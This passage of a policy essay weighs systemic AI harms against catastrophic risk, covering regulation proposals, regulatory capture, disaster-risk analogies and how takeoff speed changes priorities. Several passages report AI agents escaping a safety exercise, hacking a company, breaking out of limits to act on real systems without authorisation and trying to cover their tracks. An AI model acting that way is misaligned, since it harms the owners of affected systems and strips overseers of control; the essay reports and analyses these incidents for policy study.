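By 2025, some strategists were thinking more about deterrence between states. They expected that if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under their strategy, states would also cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The strategy would leave the most powerful AI with a few governments, and an attack on a data centre could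 start a war.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that transparency rules were no longer enough and that governments should regulate advanced models as they regulate aircraft. Models would be tested for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, gave the evaluator no power to stop a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Anthropic also proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net, which would offset some of the economic harm from AI but not the concentration of power.

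Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would outlaw any AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that is capable of disempowering humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders and Casar announced the bill in September 2026, they cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bill has not become law.

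The pause would protect companies that already sell advanced models from new competitors, although a ban, unlike a licence, gives no company the exclusive right to sell superintelligence. It would also give a single agency great power over the industry. The definition is so broad that it might cover products already on sale, since current models match people at many tasks.

A proposed treaty would extend such limits to other countries. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computation used to train a model and tracked AI chips to check that everyone complied. People could keep using today's AI.

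OpenAI's leaders prefer an agreement among companies. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not set the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

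Shared rules are meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors when it paused work on its most capable models in September. But if the companies enforce the rules themselves, the firms with the most to gain from AI will also decide how fast it develops. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* acknowledges the wider problem and rejects both a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions and one where a single company or oligopoly controls the economy.

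On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. The suit focuses on 12 September, when Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to the companies doing so together. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

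The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He objects to who controls the remedy, and a person can share that objection without ranking catastrophe any lower.

### Whether regulation would entrench the largest companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. An early post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, treats AI companies' lobbying for licences as an example. It warns that licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand AI.

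Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules at all, or rules that overemphasise some goals. The first two fears weaken the argument about licensing, because a company that wants no rules is not asking for licensing. The interviews also record only experts' perceptions and don't measure how often companies get the policies they want.

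Other industries have decades of experience with official approval. Amodei's example, aviation, is encouraging about safety but less so about regulatory capture. Flying is very safe, partly because aircraft must be certified. Yet the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, though the cost of developing an aircraft would probably keep the number of manufacturers small even without certification. Development costs may likewise keep the number of advanced AI companies small even without licensing.

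Requiring approval for medicines has had large benefits and large drawbacks. In the early 1960s an American regulator refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children elsewhere. Congress then required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had since fallen by more than half, although new drugs became rarer in other countries too.

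Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied digital markets after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. They found that websites soon reduced their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, at least in the short run. If the GDPR could have this effect without requiring a licence, a licensing law for AI probably could too. None of these cases shows whether the loss of competition would outweigh the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

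### How much time restrictions could buy

Restrictions do less good if other developers quickly catch up. The newsletter post on licensing estimated that nonproliferation would gain "at most" a few years, because training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years, and far more organisations could afford it.

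By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had reduced their estimate, writing in their second Knight First Amendment Institute essay that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI has found broadly similar gaps. In 2024 it found that open models had taken 5 to 22 months to match the best closed models on various tests, and in 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. The gap in practical usefulness may be larger, because developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests.

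A delay of a few months may still be valuable. It is long enough for a software company to repair a flaw, though not for a government to build a vaccine factory. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

Current policy also partly explains the gap. Open-weight models follow closely because companies are free to publish them, and a ban might lengthen the delay considerably. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such a ban would need ever stronger enforcement. A government might have to approve every model and restrict what researchers can publish, then extend these powers to the next technology that is both useful and dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most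 of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Supporters of nonproliferation often cite nuclear weapons, which only nine states possess. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) disagrees in part, because advanced models need specialised chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the supply of computing power. But it sees a greater obstacle in that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has no clear line between civilian and military uses. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* adds that most countries have no bomb because they decided they didn't want one. Few countries are likely to reject a technology that their businesses want to use.

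Another consideration is a widely available model's marginal risk, which is the extra harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier studies of misuse and concluded that there was too little research to tell how large this risk was. Later that year, a US government agency found that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models, and recommended monitoring them. Both reviews are now out of date because models have become much more capable, and even in 2024 the lack of evidence did not show that the risk was small.

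### Choosing another remedy

The drawbacks of nonproliferation are a reason to look for other defences against catastrophic misuse, but they don't make the threat less serious or justify doing less about it. Narayanan and Kapoor follow this reasoning when they reject nonproliferation but ask governments to spend heavily on defences against biological and cyber attacks. In their 2026 announcement, Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence.

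Governments can also regulate developers without deciding who may become one. The transparency laws in California and New York require large developers to disclose safety information, but nobody needs a licence to build a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of licensing their models one by one. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, argue that security and innovation only sometimes conflict. If they are right, governments can reduce the danger considerably before accepting serious side effects.

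These alternatives are more convincing for misuse than for misalignment. Screening DNA orders can stop a terrorist, but it might not stop a superintelligent system with many other ways to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if such a system is coming, nonproliferation looks appealing and may be necessary.

The argument from side effects can still succeed if every remedy that would work does more harm than it prevents. A government should then leave the danger alone, however terrible it is, and spend its money on problems it can improve, such as inequality. But whether a remedy does more harm than it prevents again depends on the chance of catastrophe, unless the remedy would make catastrophe more likely. Even then, it might be worth paying researchers to look for a less harmful remedy.

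In a political version of the argument, better remedies exist but governments will not adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies and legislators to work together, which the United States does badly, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A campaigner might therefore expect warnings about catastrophe to produce only harmful restrictions, and decide to campaign about something else.

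American policy so far offers limited evidence for this fear. The main state laws require disclosure, and President Trump has publicly rejected calls for regulation. But Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials considering restrictions on open-source models, limiting access to the most advanced models to trusted partners, and giving intelligence agencies more control over AI policy. He says that officials often partly reverse such steps but that some restrictions usually remain.

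Narayanan and Kapoor propose encouraging open models to counter concentrated power, but this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If having a dangerous remedy were enough to lower a problem's priority, concentrated power would have to rank lower too.

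## How public health and disaster policy rank frequent and rare hazards

Long before AI, governments had to divide money between everyday harms and disasters that might never happen. *How does climate stack up against other worst-case scenarios?* describes traffic deaths as tragic for individuals but hardly catastrophic, yet they total about 1.2 million a year worldwide. If doctors, engineers and emergency planners have good reasons for putting frequent harms first, the same reasons could support ranking systemic AI harms first.

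### Small risks to many people

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the best-known argument for attending to common, moderate risks. In 1985 he pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which is much more likely in babies born to mothers aged 40 or more. In Rose's figures, these mothers had only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 were so numerous that they had half of the affected babies, despite having the lowest individual risk.

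Rose concluded that doctors should try to lower everyone's risk a little as well as look for the people in greatest danger. He calculated that lowering a whole population's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would reduce deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. Most people would notice no benefit, since they would have stayed healthy anyway. Epidemiologists use the term "prevention paradox" for the fact that a measure that greatly benefits a population can do very little for any one person in it. John notes in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that the argument gives a sophisticated justification for controversial policies such as minimum prices for alcohol.

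Many systemic harms have this pattern. If AI cost each of 50 million workers £200 a year, few of them would complain much, but together they would lose £10 billion. Rose's work also helps explain why such harms are hard to detect. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, researchers comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only people's susceptibility would differ. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of Danish workplaces would similarly miss any effect that AI had on all of them equally.

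But extinction is also a small risk to many people. If proponents of the ranking add up small losses of income, as Rose added up small risks of disease, they can't object to adding up small risks of extinction. The main difference is that Rose's cases occur every year, whereas a catastrophe kills either a vast number of people or nobody.

Rose was also comparing two ways of preventing the same disease. He thought they seldom competed, although he gave priority to finding and controlling the causes that affect everyone. His argument therefore supports taking widespread harms seriously, but he never weighed them against a rare disaster.

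### Small and large disasters

The United Nations distinguishes "extensive" disaster risk, which comes from frequent, less severe events such as local floods and landslides, from "intensive" disaster risk, which comes from rare, severe events such as major earthquakes.

For its 2009 global assessment of disaster risk, the UN examined local disaster records from 1970 to 2007 in 12 Asian and Latin American countries. Just 0.7% of the reports accounted for 84% of the deaths and 75% of the destroyed homes. In its 2015 assessment, the UN estimated that smaller, more frequent disasters still caused $94 billion in losses over ten years in 85 countries and territories. Many of these losses fall on poor households without insurance, and a flood that destroys 20 houses rarely attracts foreign aid.

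Rose's arithmetic therefore doesn't hold for disaster deaths, most of which come from a few extreme events. In the UN's records, the smaller disasters account for 99.3% of the reports but only 16% of the deaths. The AI incident database that Grey and Segerie cite contains many small harms and no catastrophe. AI may not follow the same pattern as disasters, but a long list of small harms is poor evidence about how much of the total harm will come from large ones.

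### Limits on large accidents

Safety engineers sometimes give large accidents more weight than their expected death toll would justify. The Dutch guideline for a site that handles dangerous chemicals is that the chance of an accident killing at least N people should be no more than 10^-3/N^2 a year, where N is ten or more.

| Deaths in one accident (N) | Highest acceptable chance per year | Average deaths if accidents of this size happen that often |
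|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | One every 10,000 years |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | One every 100,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | One every million years |

Under the Dutch rule, when the death toll rises tenfold, the acceptable chance falls a hundredfold. A rule based on expected deaths would lower it only tenfold, so it would allow a 100-death accident once in a million years instead of once in 10 million. In effect, the Dutch rule gives each death in a 100-death accident ten times the weight of each death in a 10-death accident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually extend this limit to larger accidents in simple proportion, so a tenfold rise in deaths lowers the limit only tenfold.

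One reason to give large accidents extra weight is that an explosion that injures 1,000 people can overwhelm every hospital in a region, while 1,000 separate injuries do not. Anyone who accepted such a weighting for AI would have a reason to reject ranking systemic harms first, because a catastrophe would then count for more than its expected deaths.

The Dutch formula gives absurd results on that scale, however. An accident that killed 10 million people would be acceptable only if its chance were below 1 in 10^17 a year, and no AI developer could demonstrate that. The formula is also meant for deciding whether to permit a particular site, not for dividing a national budget. Since 2004, Dutch authorities have been allowed to exceed its limit if they explain why.

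The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff objected in 1984 to any formula based only on the number of deaths. They argued that an accident also matters as a signal of what may happen next. A train crash that kills many people may change little, because people already understand railways. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it led to expensive new rules and strengthened public opposition to nuclear power. Slovic and his colleagues recommended that analysts model these wider consequences instead of raising the number of deaths to some power.

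This is a strong objection to the Dutch formula, but it doesn't support ranking frequent harms higher. It suggests that a small accident with an unfamiliar technology may deserve a large response. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a safety exercise, which Sanders and Casar cited in support of their bill, mattered mainly for what it suggested about the technology.

### Preparing for asteroids and pandemics

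Asteroid surveys are a clear case of a government paying to guard against a disaster that nobody alive has seen. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. For years it spent only about $4 million annually on the search. By 2011 it had reached the target, and none of the asteroids it had found was on course to hit the Earth within a century. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and changed its orbit, which suggests that people could deflect a dangerous one with enough warning.

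NASA's asteroid survey was worth doing because it cost little and could show whether the danger was real, so NASA did not have to decide that asteroids mattered more than road deaths. AI research has no equally cheap test. Astronomers knew what they were looking for and could tell when they had found most of the asteroids. A laboratory that finds no misalignment in its current model has learned little about the model it will build in two years.

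Pandemics are a less encouraging precedent. The British government had long considered a pandemic one of the most serious risks to the country, and in 2019 an international index of preparedness ranked the United States first and Britain second. More than 230,000 people in Britain then died of COVID-19. In 2024 the official inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic.

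According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*, editions before 2023 used an influenza-like illness as the worst case for planning. Officials expected a flu plan to work for other airborne diseases, which was partly reasonable. But the flu plans did not aim to stop the virus spreading, so Britain had little capacity for mass testing or contact tracing when it needed them.

A government can rank a hazard first and still prepare for it poorly. The same could happen with AI, whichever harms rank first. A ministry that ranked extinction first but prepared for only one kind of rogue system might achieve less than one that ranked extinction fifth and prepared for several kinds.

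Britain has spent more since the disaster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes a new pandemic strategy with about £1 billion for health protection, and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres.

### Disasters that nobody remembers

Jonathan Wiener would expect governments to spend after a disaster and not before it. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), he argues that people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes because they are so rare. The title alludes to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Communities that see their catches shrink can learn from experience and agree on limits, but nobody can learn that way from a disaster that happens only once.

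Wiener gives several reasons why people neglect rare catastrophes. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an extinction. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths may move them no more than a thousand. And the threat of lawsuits or punishment can't deter a reckless company if no court would survive the disaster. The public often worries more than experts do after a memorable event such as a plane crash, but for these reasons Wiener expects experts to worry more about rare catastrophes.

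Economists may also overlook the most extreme risks. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker said that economists study recessions, floods and wars, after which recovery is possible, but have largely neglected risks that could end humanity.

Wiener's argument challenges the use of standards of evidence to justify the ranking. A government that acts only on harms it has already observed will act too late on any catastrophe that isn't preceded by a smaller one. The argument also gives people a reason to distrust their feeling that lost jobs are real and extinction is not, since they would probably feel that way whether or not the risk of extinction was serious.

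But neglect of a danger is not evidence that it is real, since people also rightly neglect imaginary disasters. AI may be an exception to Wiener's account, because films have made it easy to picture machines turning on people. Experts may be more concerned because they know more, or because specialists tend to overestimate the dangers they study, a bias the Delphi survey's organisers warned about. Wiener also cautions against misplaced priorities and against precautions that create new catastrophic risks.

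### Britain's separate lists

The British government assesses some of these hazards separately and so avoids comparing them. The 2025 register covers 89 acute risks, which are events that may need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. Officials score each one for likelihood and for impact. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, also from 2025, covers 26 problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life over a long time. It contains no probabilities, because officials found that such estimates work less well for systemic and lasting problems. They instead used scenarios and maps of how the risks affect one another.

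AI is on the chronic list. Its entry covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation and global inequality, and another entry covers the dominance of a few technology companies. These are largely the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor put first. But the AI entry also includes cyberattacks and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons, so the division between chronic and acute doesn't match the division between systemic harm and catastrophe.

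The entry includes no scenario in which people lose control of AI. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that such scenarios were in a third document, an AI risk register kept by the technology department. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had complained that the 2023 register left AI out of the acute risks even though AI could make accidents and cyberattacks worse.

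The government has since moved partly towards that view. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), AI is still a chronic risk, but officials must now show how chronic risks affect each acute one. The 2026 edition also added interference in democracy as an acute risk, along with cyberattacks on water supplies, police systems and data infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government began planning in October for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

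Even if loss of control were added to the acute list, the register could not rank it properly. The highest band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so an event that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as one that killed everyone in Britain. Planners also leave out very unlikely versions of each hazard. A 0.1% chance of human extinction within five years would get the same likelihood and impact scores as an accident at a nuclear power station. This scoring is good enough for deciding how many hospital beds are needed, but it hides the difference in scale that the case for preventing extinction depends on.

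Australian researchers have applied the British method to AI. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes their study, in which 64 experts assessed five threats, including unreliable AI agents. The researchers judged current safeguards inadequate. The study shows that officials could treat AI as a source of emergencies, but its assessments are expert opinions and have the same weaknesses as those in the Delphi survey.

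Separate lists keep chronic problems from being left out just because nobody can give them a probability, but they don't settle how a finance minister should divide money between the lists. One partial answer is that work on chronic problems can make disasters less deadly. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible for the 2025 analysis, wrote in its foreword that years of underinvestment in public services and a failure to address inequality had made COVID-19 worse. He had a political interest in blaming earlier governments, but COVID-19 death rates were much higher in poor areas than in rich ones. To the extent that he is right, spending to reduce inequality also gives some protection against pandemics, which raises the break-even probability for work on catastrophe alone.

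### What carries over to AI

Most of the rules in these fields depend on records of past events. Rose could count births, and Dutch engineers can use the histories of thousands of similar tanks to estimate how often one will leak. British officials can draw on earlier pandemics even when estimating the chance of one from an unknown germ, which they put at 5% to 25% over five years. Nobody has such a record for an AI catastrophe, and the House of Lords Library describes both the likelihood and the impact of losing control of AI as uncertain. The Dutch formula and the register's scores therefore can't determine how high AI catastrophe should rank, and Rose's arithmetic can't show that systemic harms should rank above it.

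The practice of funding protection against both frequent and rare hazards is easier to apply to AI. Health ministries pay for blood pressure checks and for vaccine stockpiles, and neither Rose nor the UN treated frequent harm as a reason to stop preparing for rare disasters. This is weak evidence against ranking a whole class of AI harms first. Governments may fund both because each department defends its own budget, and they still have to decide how much to spend on each kind of hazard.

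British planners also prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. They can justify stockpiles and response teams without knowing how likely any one cause is. This approach is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It would help if someone used AI to start a cyberattack or a pandemic, but it would do little against human extinction.

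Near misses might provide some of the missing data. When a serious fault occurs at an American nuclear reactor, regulators estimate how likely it was to end in damage to the reactor's core, so they can learn about meltdowns from events that stopped short of one. The British government is considering how to identify and report near misses with AI. After several years, such reports could show how often AI agents get past one safeguard and how often the next one stops them. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, analysts would still have to guess at the later steps, which nobody has yet observed.

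## How the ranking depends on the speed of AI progress

Regulators can learn from near misses only if enough time passes between the first small failures and a very large one. That time depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly people start to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to arrive slowly. They reject fast takeoff and rank systemic harms first within the median future they describe.

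### From a new model to a changed economy

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use those products, and organisations and laws gradually change to suit them. The review in Jotwell gives an example from legal practice. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt it.

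Each stage has its own maximum speed. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Organisations can take even longer to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly raised measured productivity. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

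Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI is spreading in a similar way. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used it in 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Use has grown since then, but these figures show how far everyday use can lag behind what a product can do.

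Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. Regulators can step in too. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could be too late if adoption were very fast, and they call the speed of adoption a key measure to watch.

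This argument is strongest for harms that require wide adoption, such as job losses. It is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for wide adoption, and for an AI system that escapes while its developer is still testing it. So slow adoption may delay many of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor rank first more than those they rank second.

### Combining a slow future with a fast one

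A minister who is unsure how fast AI will improve has to weight the risks of slow and fast progress by how likely each is. If there is a 10% chance of a fast takeoff, a 20% risk that everyone dies if it happens and a 0.1% risk if it doesn't, the overall risk is 2.09%. This is above the illustrative break-even probability of 1.25%, and almost all of it comes from the fast takeoff, even though the minister considers that unlikely.

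| Chance of fast takeoff | Overall risk of catastrophe | Lives saved on average by removing 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30% | 239,000 |
| 5% | 1.10% | 876,000 |
| 6% | 1.29% | 1.04 million |
| 10% | 2.09% | 1.67 million |
| 49% | 9.85% | 7.88 million |

On these figures, work against catastrophe ranks first once a fast takeoff is about 6% likely. Progress is slow in the median future in every row of the table, so a median forecast cannot determine the ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the median forecast and still have the priorities in the wrong order.

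Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong". They see their view and the expectation of imminent superintelligence as separate accounts of how technology affects society, which people cannot easily blend. This makes relying on the median riskier than it would be if the other possibilities were close to it, so the error to plan for is a large one.

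The minister's figures are invented, and people who study AI would choose very different ones. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Combined with the minister's other two figures, that would make a fast takeoff at least about 50% likely. Franzen worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another.

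The speed of progress changes the ranking only if the break-even probability lies between the risk under slow progress and the risk under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, for example, put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. At either speed, the systemic programme would come first if the catastrophe killed 800 million people, which gives a break-even probability of 12.5%, and work against catastrophe would come first if it killed everyone, which gives 1.25%.

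A fast takeoff might also leave too little time for safety work to achieve much. Suppose the programme against catastrophe removes 1% of the risk if progress is slow, but only 0.1% in a fast takeoff. With the minister's other figures, that programme ranks first only if the probability of a fast takeoff is above about 61%. Someone could therefore expect a fast takeoff and still put systemic harms first, if they thought hardly anything done now would make it safer.

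### Systemic harms if progress is fast

The calculation so far assumes that the systemic programme does the same amount of good at either speed, but some systemic harms would be much worse if progress were fast. Suppose an occupation employs a million people, 30,000 of whom retire or change career each year. If AI removes 400,000 of these jobs over 20 years, employers can cut the necessary 20,000 a year by not replacing some of the people who leave. If AI removes them in two years, about 340,000 people lose their jobs. Young people would find fewer openings in both cases, but in the slow one they would have longer to choose a different career.

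Faster AI progress would probably also make concentrated power more dangerous. A company whose AI systems did its research could get far ahead of its rivals and regulators. A coup by a small group would depend on machines that can replace soldiers and civil servants, and these might arrive before any legislature had passed laws about who may command them.

Other systemic harms depend more on how many organisations use the same algorithm than on how capable it is. The hiring software that repeatedly rejected the same applicants between 2018 and 2022 was in use before ChatGPT came out. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would not by itself worsen that problem, but it might if employers rushed to buy the same new model.

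If the systemic programme did three times as much good in a fast takeoff, the minister's ranking would flip when a fast takeoff was 6.6% likely instead of 5.8%. If it did ten times as much good, the ranking would flip at about 13%. The programme would have to do at least 16 times as much good for systemic harms to come first however likely a fast takeoff was.

The same panel of experts expected Americans' reported cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about one and a half times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, and the chance of catastrophe by 2030 to be more than 12 times as high. This comparison is rough, because cybercrime is only one systemic harm, and the loss of democracy might depend much more on speed. But the forecasts suggest that faster progress strengthens the case for work on catastrophe more than the case for work on systemic harms.

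### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view

Many forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to reach a sudden moment when self-improvement began.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which followed in September 2025, argued that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a better technical design cannot remove them. For example, a new drug still needs trials on patients, however clever the system that designed it. The guide also said that AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improvement, but it acknowledged in a footnote that its whole thesis might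 be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

The guide also told readers not to change their minds because of a single product, whether by accepting the normal-technology view after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 or by rejecting it after a breakthrough the next day. This advice is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is about how slowly society changes. But it also means that news about AI's abilities can hardly count against the view until the effects on society arrive, and a government may have to decide before then.

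IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their limits and acted against real computer systems without authorisation.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing AI, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could get better at hacking, because they had given too little weight to its "jaggedness", meaning that it can be far better at some tasks than at others. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the most difficult simulated company network the institute had built, which suggests that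 they were right to correct this last view.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think many of their distinctive claims have held up. They expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, and the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is reassuring about the known incidents. But an agent that covered its tracks well would not be among them, so they are weaker evidence that people will notice the next problem in time.

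Their correction about development may matter more for the ranking than they acknowledge. A year earlier, they had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, so there was less need to worry about how fast its capabilities improved. But if an agent can do damage while its developer is testing it, faster improvement is dangerous even when few people use the product, and slow adoption gives institutions no extra time to prepare for that danger.

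When Narayanan and Kapoor announced their new organisation with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor and colleagues take AI self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress towards it, to give people early warning of its effects. They want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks. They still expect society to change more slowly than the technology, because the pace depends on how quickly people and organisations change.

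### Why critics think the view fails

The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and thinks the resulting models would be so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. These models might get around obstacles that slow people down, for example by designing a substitute for a scarce material or persuading officials to approve a product. If the forecast is right, institutions would have years instead of decades to adapt, and neither the normal-technology view nor the ranking that depends on it would hold.

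The disagreement is partly about where AI can learn what it needs. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the assumptions behind slow timelines, asks whether artificial general intelligence could be developed in isolation from the real world. If AI has to learn by doing real jobs, slow adoption also slows its improvement. Otherwise, a company could develop a far more capable system in a laboratory while most offices were still getting used to the last one.

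Some critics reject the view without predicting a fast takeoff. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting AI much more than the technology itself. It adds that a transformation could take decades and still be unlike any earlier one, because AI can do the thinking that previous machines only helped people to do.

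The reply compares Narayanan and Kapoor with chess players who thought people would always have something to add. Garry Kasparov beat 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He then argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but from around 2013 the human partner no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual because speed matters so much in it, and they expect people using AI to remain at least as capable as AI alone in most other work. The reply's counterexample is predicting protein shapes, where speed was not the obstacle. People had been stuck at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

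Both examples have clear right answers, which many jobs do not. Still, if people did stop adding anything useful, they might be unable to supervise AI properly even if progress were slow. The minister's 0.1% figure for the risk in a slow future would then be too low. If that risk were 1.25% or more, work against catastrophe would come first even if there were no chance of a fast takeoff.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions now looks less likely to hold, though it has not clearly failed. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since outdone champion debaters and professional charity canvassers. But Narayanan and Kapoor had said beforehand that donations were a poor test, because people often give willingly.

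### Whether AI can do AI research

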